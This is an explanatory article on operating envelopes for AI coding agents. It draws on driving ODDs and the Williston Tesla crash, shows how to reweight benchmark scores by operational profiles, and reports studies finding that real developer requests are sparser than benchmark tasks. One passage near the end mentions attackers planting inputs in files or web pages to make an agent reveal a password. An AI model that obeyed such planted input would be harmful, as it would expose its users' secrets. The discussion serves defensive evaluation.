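# Operating envelopes for AI software agents and the gap between test inputs and real inputs

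## What an operating envelope is and where the idea comes from

An operating envelope for an AI agent is an explicit statement of the conditions under which its makers intend it to work and claim that its test results hold. The idea comes from engineering, especially automated driving, where manufacturers state the roads, speeds and weather that a system can handle. Software agents need something similar because the work people give them can be quite unlike the tests.

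Suppose a coding agent's makers test it on several hundred bug reports from well-known open-source projects, and it fixes 80% of the bugs. Each report describes the fault in a few paragraphs, gives steps to reproduce it and quotes the error message. The project's automated tests run without trouble and determine whether a fix worked. Then a developer at a small company opens the agent in a private repository unlike any of those projects, types "login is broken again, please fix" without an error message, and leaves the agent unattended. The repository contains two login systems, one of them half retired, and its test suite has not run since spring. The agent also has a password for the live customer database, which it never had during testing.

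The agent may do well here, but we can't tell from the 80% figure, because its makers tested it on a different kind of request, in a different kind of repository, with different permissions.

The agent in this example is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools (to search files, edit them or run commands) and acting on the results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and sets its limits. The input is everything that reaches the agent: the developer's one-line message, earlier messages, the files the agent opens, the results of its tools and the state of its surroundings, which here include a defunct test suite and a working password. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the several hundred bug reports.

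An operating envelope for this agent might allow bug reports that include a way to reproduce the fault, in repositories whose tests run, with no access to live systems. The lunchtime request fails all of these conditions. The agent might still be useful on it, but the 80% figure no longer applies, and someone has to decide what should happen instead. The agent could refuse, ask for the error message, continue with fewer permissions or hand the job to a person. Each of these responses is called a fallback, and the check that triggers it before the agent acts is called a gate.

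### Origins in aviation and driving

Aviation has long worked this way. An aviation authority approves an aircraft design together with operating limitations, not as safe in general. These limitations include maximum speeds and weights and whether the aircraft may fly into icing, and pilots find them in the flight manual. The word "envelope" also has a history in aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can safely fly.

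In automated driving, the equivalent of an operating envelope is the operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a document of driving automation terms by SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. SAE first issued the document in January 2014, and the newest revision is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). The 2021 version defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a driverless vehicle that works only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

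In another of the examples, a highway system that needs visible lane lines comes to a short stretch where they have faded. It uses other information, such as its digital map and the car in front, and SAE does not necessarily count such a brief change as leaving the ODD. If the lines disappear for longer, the system prompts the person in the car to take over. So even with a written condition, something in the vehicle has to determine whether a lapse counts as leaving the ODD.

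J3016 is a vocabulary, and SAE says explicitly that it is not a safety standard. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) provides a taxonomy of conditions for writing down a particular ODD. It sorts them into scenery (road types, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (rain, wind, light, data connection) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). A manufacturer can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another, and the boundaries must be objective.

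ASAM's *OpenODD*, a proposal for machine-readable ODDs from an association of carmakers and their suppliers, gives a sensible account of how complete such a statement can be. No list of conditions will cover everything the world may contain, but an ODD can and should classify every item on a given list as either inside or outside the domain.

ISO wants systems to have a fallback for when they leave their ODD, but ISO 34503 does not cover basic procedures for testing the listed conditions or requirements for monitoring them on the road. Manufacturers have to settle those matters elsewhere, and testing and monitoring are most of the work. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, sets out what a manufacturer must demonstrate once it has defined the vehicle's limits: that the vehicle drives safely inside them, that it detects when they no longer hold,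 and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk.

### A domain on paper: the Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a semitrailer at 74 mph as the truck was turning left across the car's lanes. The car passed underneath the trailer, the impact sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The car was running on Autopilot, which here meant cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, plus automatic steering within the lane. The fullest account is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

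Investigators found no mechanical failure. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, so the car neither braked nor warned the driver. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to "highways and limited-access roads" with a fully attentive driver. Traffic joins and leaves limited-access roads by ramps, so a car on one would seldom meet a truck turning across its path. US-27A, where the crash happened, has four lanes and a median, but side roads meet it directly.

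The NTSB sorted Tesla's limits into hard constraints, which the car enforced, and soft constraints, which Tesla gave drivers as cautions on the screen and in the manual. Autopilot would not start unless the driver had latched the seat belt. Where the car could not detect a speed limit, cruise control held it to 45 mph. The car also warned drivers who kept their hands off the wheel too long, but the limit was lenient. During the final trip, the car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot. The restriction to certain roads was a soft constraint.

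The car used satellite position, map data and its camera to identify the type of road it was on, so it had the information needed to restrict where Autopilot could be used. The software classed the two-lane road at the start of the trip as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit there. It classed US-27A as "preferred", with a ceiling of 90 mph. But Autopilot could switch on whatever the road type.

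The NTSB attributed the crash primarily to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it said was due to overreliance on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. More generally, the NTSB found that the risk of misuse remains if automated systems do not restrict themselves to the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to enforce those limits.

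The NTSB made that recommendation about an SAE Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises throughout. US federal policy at the time applied the ODD mainly to systems that drive without supervision. The NTSB argued that the concept matters just as much at Level 2, because those systems have more limitations. A developer who reviews an agent's changes before accepting them has roughly the role of a Level 2 driver, so the argument seems to apply to these agents too.

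Christopher Hart, a member of the board, wrote in a separate statement that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget or ignore it. He also found the wording ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway. The manual defined the domain in two ways. One page allowed "highways and limited-access roads", which arguably put the driver inside the domain, but the next described highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which put him outside it.

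Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel and made the timing of alerts depend partly on road type. Drivers could still turn on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. In March 2019, a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, again struck a truck crossing a highway. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers that crash. The NTSB also listed risk assessment of the ODD among the safety issues in its 2020 report on a crash in Mountain View, California.

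The principle is now fairly ordinary. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a driving system should engage only inside its declared operational design domain (ODD) and otherwise block engagement or begin a safe fallback. They note that markets such as Germany legally require compliance with the ODD.

### Allowed, tested and arriving inputs

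ISO distinguishes the ODD, which is a specification of the system, from the "target operational domain", which is the real conditions where the system will run. (There is also a "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.) The standard is a little confusing about which of the first two should be larger. ISO describes the target domain as often containing the ODD and more, but shortly afterwards expects the ODD to contain the target domain. Both make sense if the first describes how deployments tend to turn out and the second is a requirement on anyone who wants to operate there. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk.

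The tests are missing from this pair, and for a software agent they need a place of their own. That gives three sets:

- *E*, the inputs the envelope allows
- *T*, the inputs the makers tested
- *R*, the inputs that arrive in use

A benchmark score measures how an agent performs on *T*, the makers' claim is about *E*, and what users get depends on *R*. Each way these three can differ has its own consequence.

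| Where the input falls | Coding example | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In *R* and *E*, and much like *T* | A detailed bug report in a popular web framework with working tests | The score is evidence about it |
| In *R* and *E*, but unlike *T* | An equally detailed report in an old scientific package, when the tests covered only web frameworks | The envelope claims more than the tests support |
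| In *R* but outside *E* | "Login is broken again, please fix" | A gate has to catch it, or the agent works without evidence |
| In *T*, but unlike *R* | Bugs of a kind that this company never has | The score includes work nobody asks for |

*T* is a finite list, and almost no real request will match an item on it exactly, so any claim about *E* rests on a judgement that some untested inputs are "much like" tested ones. Frequency matters as well. Two companies can send an agent the same kinds of request in very different proportions. Engineers call the kinds of request and their proportions an operational profile. Hawkins cites a proposal by Koopman and Fratrik that an ODD should include expected distributions, covering elements that are rare but in scope, such as toll booths.

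At Williston, *E* and *T* were not in conflict. After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, tested the Tesla on a track. Its emergency braking avoided most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. According to the NTSB, none of the companies the regulator contacted said their braking systems of that period were designed for crossing traffic. Such a system is reasonably suited to roads without crossing traffic, which is roughly what the manual described. The problem was that *R* included crossing traffic and there was no gate between *R* and the system.

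The sets are more likely to differ for software agents, partly because requests are free text. The conditions in an ODD mostly have units, or at least a recognisable look. Ünal and colleagues worked with 232 road concepts, from lane markings to kinds of weather, and could collect photographs of every one. The same holds in some other fields that have adopted the ODD. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) describe a railway system that inspects images of welds. Its ODD sets limits on brightness, on rotation (30 degrees either way) and on how far the part may shift in the picture (5 millimetres). They think every use of AI could adopt ODDs, and the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has argued for extending them to general AI systems. But free-text requests have no comparable units, and a small change in wording can greatly change the task. "Fix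 the login bugs" is one letter longer than "fix the login bug" but could take a week more work. If an envelope allows "well-specified bug reports", sensible people will disagree about which reports qualify, just as they would about which roads count if a manual allows "highways".

Tools are another reason. A car keeps its original sensors and brakes, and the manufacturer decides when to update its software, as Tesla did for its whole fleet in 2016. An agent's user can connect a new tool at any time, and the company behind an existing tool can change what the tool returns without telling anyone. Tool results are themselves inputs, so a run may start well inside the envelope and leave it partway through, when the agent opens a kind of file its makers never considered.

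The biggest difference is probably that users choose an agent's task. Every automated car has the same job, so its ODD only has to describe the surroundings. A coding agent may be asked to fix a bug and then to migrate a database, so its envelope has to cover the tasks as well as the surroundings. Success makes this harder because it can encourage users to test the limits. Hart expected this of owners impressed by their cars, and a developer whose agent has just fixed ten bugs has good reason to try it on something more ambitious. *R* may therefore drift towards the edge of *E* as the agent succeeds on tasks in the middle.

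Hart worried that automated driving lacks a "graceful exit", since stopping an unresponsive driver's car in a fast lane may be as dangerous as letting it continue. Software has an advantage here, because a coding agent that gets a request outside its envelope can usually stop and ask with little disruption, provided it checks before it changes the live database.

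## How to calculate real performance from a test score

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks its makers chose. To estimate an agent's performance for a particular group of users, we need its success rate on each kind of request and the share of those users' requests that each kind makes up. The success rates come from the test results, and the shares are called the operational profile.

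### The operational profile

John Musa developed the idea for telephone software. In 1973 he was a software manager at Bell Labs, under pressure to deliver more reliable products faster and cheaper. His account in StickyMinds, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, uses the example of Fone Follower, a lightly disguised AT&T product that forwards a subscriber's calls. The team lists every operation the product performs and gives each one a probability. Musa (1999) puts answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager at 18% of operations. The testers then divide their test cases in roughly the same proportions. Fax calls got 85 of Fone Follower's 500 test cases, or 17%.

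Musa found the shares easier to get than testers feared. Some came from an earlier release or a similar product, and some from the business case the company required before approving the project. He thought even a profile with errors was far better than none.

Frequencies matter because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

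### Reweighting the score

In its most detailed form, the calculation runs over every possible input. For each input, take 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't, multiply by the probability that the input arrives, and add up the results. Nobody can list every input to a coding agent, so in practice testers group inputs into types and use the success rate within each type:

success inside the envelope = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

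Here *w* is a type's share of the real requests inside the envelope, and *p* is the agent's success rate on that type. The shares add up to 1.

An ordinary benchmark score is the same sum, weighted by the test set's shares instead of the real ones. Quoting it as a forecast therefore assumes that the two sets of shares match, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) pointed out for an earlier generation of AI systems. The correction is to reweight the results by the real shares, which statisticians call post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method on a set of rewritten prompts that may contain too many easy questions.

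*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure for Germany is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by reweighting their separate results for cats and dogs to match that ratio.

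A change in the mix of inputs affects the average more when the success rates are further apart. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) tested models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o got 91% on one and 55% on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90% and 84%. If the harder set's share of the work rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's weighted average drops from 87% to 59%, and Sonnet's drops from 89% to 85%.

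The correction is sometimes small. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The leading model scored 79.7% when all subjects counted equally and 77.6% when science and mathematics counted more, and the models' ranking did not change. A leaderboard can therefore rank agents correctly for a company's work even if its scores are inaccurate for that work.

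### A worked example

Take an invented coding agent whose envelope allows two types of request. Well-specified requests describe the fault and how to check the fix, and underspecified ones leave out something important. (This envelope is looser than the one in the login example, which required a way to reproduce the fault.) The test set contains 90% well-specified tasks, of which the agent solves 92%, and 10% underspecified tasks, of which it solves 70%:

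0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 70% = 89.8%

Suppose that real users write less carefully than benchmark authors, so that inside the envelope the shares are 20% and 80%:

0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 70% = 74.4%

The agent is exactly as good at each type as it was before, but its success rate is 15.4 points lower.

Some real requests also fall outside the envelope. If *a* is the share that falls inside, then

overall success = *a* × success inside + (1 − *a*) × success outside

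With a quarter of requests outside, and the agent solving 40% of those:

0.75 × 74.4% + 0.25 × 40% = 65.8%

That costs another 8.6 points, so the benchmark score was 24 points too high for these users.

The difference looks worse when several tasks must all succeed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability that the next *n* tasks all succeed. If the tasks are independent, this is the success rate raised to the power *n*. The chance of ten successes in a row is 34% at the benchmark's success rate and 1.5% at the real one.

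### What each remedy can recover

It helps to count failures. Out of 100 real requests, the agent in the example does this:

| Request | Number | Solved | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside, well-specified | 15 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Inside, underspecified | 60 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| Outside | 25 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 34.2 |

Reweighting the score would lower the published figure from 89.8% to 74.4% but wouldn't fix any of these failures. It's still worth doing, because makers who try to raise the old score will prioritize the wrong improvements. Solving every well-specified task would add 7.2 points to the old score but only 1.2 points in use. Raising the success rate on underspecified requests from 70% to 80% would add 1 point to the old score and 6 points in use.

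The makers can also try to change the requests. Suppose the agent asks for missing details and gets them half the time. Then 30 of the 60 underspecified requests become well-specified, and overall success rises by 6.6 points to 72.4%. (This assumes that the agent does as well on a clarified request as on one that was clear from the start.)

A gate can prevent only the 15 failures outside the envelope. A perfect gate, which doesn't exist in practice, would send all 25 outside requests to a person. The agent would then attempt 75 requests and solve 55.8 of them, or 74.4%. Its failures would drop from 34.2 to 19.2, but the person would also receive 10 requests that the agent would have solved. The total number of solved requests would therefore rise only if the person could solve more than 10 of the 25. The agent's success rate would still be 15.4 points below its benchmark score, because that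 part of the loss comes from requests inside the envelope.

The makers might be tempted to redraw the envelope so that it excludes underspecified requests. Success inside would jump to 92%, which is better than the original score, but only 15% of requests would qualify. The other 85% would have a success rate of about 61%:

0.15 × 92% + 0.85 × 61.2% = 65.8%

Narrowing the envelope helps users only if the requests it excludes are handled better, so a success rate inside an envelope means little unless the makers also state *a*.

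### Failures too rare to show up in tests

A success rate counts a clumsy fix and a deleted customer database as one failure each. Makers hope to see no deleted databases during testing. If they see none, they need to know how much that proves about real use.

Suppose the true failure rate is *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

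(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credits it to the statistician Hanley. The rule is accurate enough even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. The paper applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

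If an agent completes 300 test tasks without deleting anything it shouldn't, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful deletions is 1%. On that evidence, a company that sends it 1,000 requests a week can't rule out ten wrongful deletions a week. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a wrongful deletion. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on one coding benchmark. At that price, 3,000 runs cost nearly $10,000. Most makers can't run enough tests to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

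The limit also holds only for the profile that the trials came from. Suppose the 300 runs had the test set's mix of 90% well-specified and 10% underspecified tasks. Only 30 runs were then underspecified, and 30 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10% on such tasks. Underspecified requests make up 80% of real requests inside the envelope, so the limit for real use there is about 8%. No trials were run outside the envelope, so they set no limit on the failure rate there.

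### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the makers know what share of real inputs each type makes up, that success rates are stable within each type, that trials are independent, and that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure. Real deployments violate all these assumptions to some degree, and some violations do more harm than others.

Moderate errors in the estimated share of each request type are tolerable. With two types, the result shifts by the error in the share times the difference between their success rates. If underspecified requests are really 70% of those inside the envelope rather than 80%, success inside is 76.6% instead of 74.4%. If the makers know a share only roughly, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. A share between 60% and 90% puts success inside between 72% and 79%, and the makers may not be able to honestly claim anything more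 precise.

It is worse if the tests left out a type altogether, since no weighting can make up for observations that nobody made. Types with few tests cause a milder version of the same problem. If the test set in the example has 500 tasks, only 50 are underspecified. The original score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points either way. The reweighted figure has a margin of about 10 points, because four-fifths of its weight now rests on those 50 tasks. Had the makers followed Musa and given underspecified tasks 400 of the 500 places, the margin would be under 4 points. (A developer who has logs can also skip the types and run the agent on a sample of past requests.)

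Zhao proposes that makers judge an agent by the upper limit on its failure rate, which accounts for this uncertainty. In his example, a customer-support system must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. Its estimated failure rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the system.

**Stable rates within a type.** This assumption probably fails most often. Wiesbrock's criterion is to keep splitting types until any sample from one type is likely to have the same failure rate, though he admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. "Underspecified" is a broad type. For example, the agent might solve 85% of the requests that lack an error message and 55% of those that don't say which program is broken. If the test set has equal numbers of each, the success rate for the type is 70%, as in the example. If real users send four of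 the harder requests for every easier one, that rate is 61%, and success inside the envelope falls to 67.2%.

Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That figure is a worst case, and we can't tell from it how often users choose the bad formats.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect these hidden differences to work against users. It uses the example of a bridge that alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, where the long spans represent gaps in an AI model's knowledge. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A test that counts each gap once will therefore understate how often users'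 tasks fall in the large gaps. This result comes from a theoretical model that assumes tasks are spread evenly across the whole space. Gans also shows that users do better if they can tell where the weak spots are and avoid them.

Success rates also depend on the harness. Ndzomga used agents' results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict their scores on the whole benchmark. The best predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when holding out every agent that shared a harness. The accuracy of the predicted rankings fell much less. Makers who change the harness should remeasure the success rates before reweighting them.

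**Independent trials.** Dependence between trials can make the average much less certain, though it doesn't bias it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software faults, draws on only 12 repositories. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that tasks from one codebase may share features that shift all models' results together, and it checks its conclusions by resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks. In the extreme case, where every task in a repository has the same outcome, 300 runs without a failure across 12 repositories provide only as much evidence as 12 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 22%.

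Agents make this worse in use, because what one task leaves behind becomes part of the next task's environment. A bad change to a configuration file on Monday can spoil everything the agent does on Tuesday. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that start in a fresh session, explicitly excluding agents that carry memory or tool results between tasks. For agents, Zhao suggests that the unit of assessment may have to be a complete job, with a defined end and a reset before the next one. That gives cleaner statistics but far fewer trials for the same money.

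The calculation assumes there is no adversary, because the shares in an operational profile describe what people ordinarily send. An attacker who finds one input that makes the agent reveal a password can send it every day, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. Three thousand clean runs don't rule this out, because the attacker isn't sampling from the same profile. The attacker doesn't have to be a user either, since the agent's input includes every file and web page it opens. Zhao recommends handling such cases separately, with adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. The makers then have to ask whether any input that can reach the agent would cause the failure, no matter how rare that input usually is.

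## How real requests differ from benchmark tasks

The worked example in the last section used made-up figures. It assumed that 80% of the requests inside the envelope leave out something important, and that the agent's success rate on them is 22 points lower. In 2026 researchers measured both figures for coding agents. Such incomplete requests were about as common as the example assumed, at least among requests that people type themselves, but they seem to lower the success rate by only around 6 points. A bigger difference between real requests and benchmark tasks is that most real requests ask for something other than bug fixes and new features, which make up most of the tasks in coding benchmarks.

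### What people leave out

Much of the public evidence comes from one collection of logs, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains sessions from open-source developers who use Entire, a tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts.

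*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares 718 requests from an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions with the problem statements in two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Verified has 500 tasks, all from Python projects, and Pro has 731 harder tasks in several languages. Each task pairs a problem statement with tests that check whether the agent's change works. The comparison covers 1,229 benchmark problems, because it leaves out two Pro tasks that were neither bug fixes nor feature requests.

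The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the contents of every request into kinds of information based on GitHub's issue templates. A bug report can contain a problem statement, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, environment details (such as the operating system and version numbers) and additional information such as links and dates. A feature request can contain a statement of the feature, the motivation for it and additional information.

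| Information | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bugs: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bugs: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bugs: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Almost all the real requests and benchmark problems include a problem statement. In 88% of the real requests, the problem statement appears alone or with only additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. People wrote 87% of the real requests in a casual style, while 94% of the benchmark problems are formal.

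A request is "sparse" here if it contains few kinds of information, even if it is long. GPT-5.4 was instructed to count error messages as part of the problem statement, so a developer who pastes in a 200-line error trace and types "fix this" has made a sparse request. That probably explains why the real requests are fairly long, averaging 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. A request that says only "Login is broken again, please fix" is sparser than many of the requests in the 88%.

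The 88% also depends on what counts as a real request. Kim and colleagues kept only the first request of each session, and only if it asked for new code or debugging, which left 1,589. They then removed 871, nearly all because a person hadn't written them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced 523 of them in its planning mode, and another tool had added its own text around 221. Removing them makes sense in a study of how people write, but the agent still has to work from these texts, and a plan drafted by a model is probably quite detailed. If all 871 were detailed, sparse requests would make up only about 40% of the 1,589. A company working out its own operational profile should include requests like the ones removed here.

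The developers in SWE-chat are an unusual group who adopted a new tool early, work in public repositories, and agreed to publish their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, and none come from private company code. The collection also changes quickly. Between its April and September releases, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that survived into users' commits rose from 44% to 59%.

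### What the missing information costs

Comparing an agent's success rate on real requests with its benchmark score doesn't isolate the effect of sparse wording, because the tasks also differ. Researchers have instead rewritten benchmark tasks to look like real requests. In *Saving SWE-bench* (2026), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang studied how developers interact with agents and used the patterns they found to turn existing tasks into user-style requests, which are less specific than the original issues. The underlying task stays the same, so a change in the score should come from the new wording. But Kim and colleagues point out that this method changes several properties of the request at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them matters.

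Kim and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 sort the original text of each problem statement by kind of information, without rewording it. They could then leave out any kind and have the model rewrite the rest in a casual, commanding style, keeping code and error messages intact. This works only for tasks whose original text contains every kind of information, and only 302 did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only the environment details, which the researchers filled in from the software container where the task runs. After quality checks removed 22 tasks, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests remained. These formed 381 "task families", each consisting of one task and its many possible wordings.

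For the realistic version of the benchmark, they gave the agent only the problem statement in about three-quarters of the tasks and the problem statement plus additional information in the rest, as in the SWE-chat sample. They ran seven models three times each in the same simple harness. All seven solved fewer tasks:

| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording | Change | Bug fixes | Features |
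| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

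The average drop is 6.4 points, about 14% of the tasks the models had solved before. Six of the seven models also cost more per task, by 6% on average, so they apparently did extra searching that didn't make up for the missing information.

The score is 6.4 points lower when all requests are sparse than when all are fully detailed. Raising the share of sparse requests from the benchmarks' 7% to the 88% found in real use would therefore lower the score by about 5 points (0.81 × 6.4).

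Kim and colleagues also report that realistic wording changes the models' ranking, but this is their weakest result. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from one point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to half a point ahead. The shift is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers selected this pair from the 21 possible pairs of seven models.

### Which information matters

To find out which omissions lowered the success rate, the researchers started with the complete requests and removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. For bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment details and the steps to reproduce lowered the success rate by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered it by a further 8.0 points, and by at least 7 for every model.

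A real request can describe a problem without specifying which fix the user wants. One RealSWE task asks for a fix to an error in Sphinx, a documentation generator, about duplicate glossary terms "caused by different casing". The request includes the warning message, so the agent can find the relevant code easily enough. But the agent could then make the glossary treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, merge the two entries, or allow the duplicate without an error. Each of these changes removes the error, and a sentence about the desired behaviour would make clear which one the user wants.

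A feature request already describes most of the desired behaviour, which may be why models lost fewer points on these requests. The most useful addition is the motivation, and removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average. The evidence for this effect is weaker. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points, while the other three models lost 2 or 3 each, which is within the noise. The average effect also narrowly misses significance in one of the paper's two analyses.

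Results hardly changed when the researchers made the wording casual but kept all the information. The average change was zero for bug fixes and −1.8 points for features, and none of the eight comparisons was significant. Makers can therefore probably leave tone out of an agent's operating envelope.

The envelope for the login example allowed only bug reports that include a way to reproduce the fault. That condition would exclude 91% of bug requests in the SWE-chat sample and, judging by Kim and colleagues' evidence, would barely raise the success rate. Requiring reports to state the desired behaviour would help more but would exclude 95%. Neither condition is practical if users keep writing requests as they do now, which is a reason to build agents that ask for the missing information or infer it.

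Steps to reproduce a bug may matter less in a benchmark task than in some real requests. The benchmark's container holds the code in the environment where the tests run, so an agent can look up the version numbers and try to trigger the fault itself, and may not need to be told how. A developer whose bug appears only on a customer's phone can't give the agent that environment, so the agent may depend heavily on the steps the developer provides.

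The 8 points for desired behaviour could also be too high, because the tests come from the original task. If the request no longer specifies which behaviour the user wants, an agent can choose a sensible one and still fail. SWE-bench Pro makes this more likely. Its tasks include a list of requirements that describe what the tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the problem statement before splitting the statement into parts. In bug reports, some of those requirements were presumably classed as desired behaviour and removed with it. Some real users would also have rejected the agent's choice, but others would have accepted it.

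The tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rescored leading agents. One agent's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, and others lost about 11 to 17 points. These drops are around twice the effect of realistic wording, although the two effects were measured on different agents. Rewritten tasks keep the original tests, so both columns of success rates in RealSWE are probably too high. It's hard to say how stricter tests would change the difference between them.

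Finally, none of the seven models was among the strongest when the paper appeared. A stronger model might be better at guessing what the user wants, but within this group the better models lost about the same fraction of their successes as the weaker ones.

### Requests for other kinds of work

RealSWE covers bug fixes and new features because the benchmarks do. Only 27% of the sessions in its snapshot began with a request labelled as new code or debugging. In the larger September collection, Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific request was to explain existing code or behaviour (18% of prompts), followed by operations in Git, the system that tracks changes to code (13%), and new code and debugging (12% each). Another 32% fitted none of the categories. In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that was eventually committed and used the agent for other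 things.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) of JetBrains found a similar spread in a different population. They analysed 4,782 sessions between software engineers and the coding agent in the company's programming editors. A model labelled each of the roughly 14,000 user messages with one of 16 task types. Bug fixes accounted for 26% of messages and new features for 19%, whereas together they make up 94% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The other messages asked the agent to explain code, answer general programming questions, plan or review a change, tidy up code or run something.

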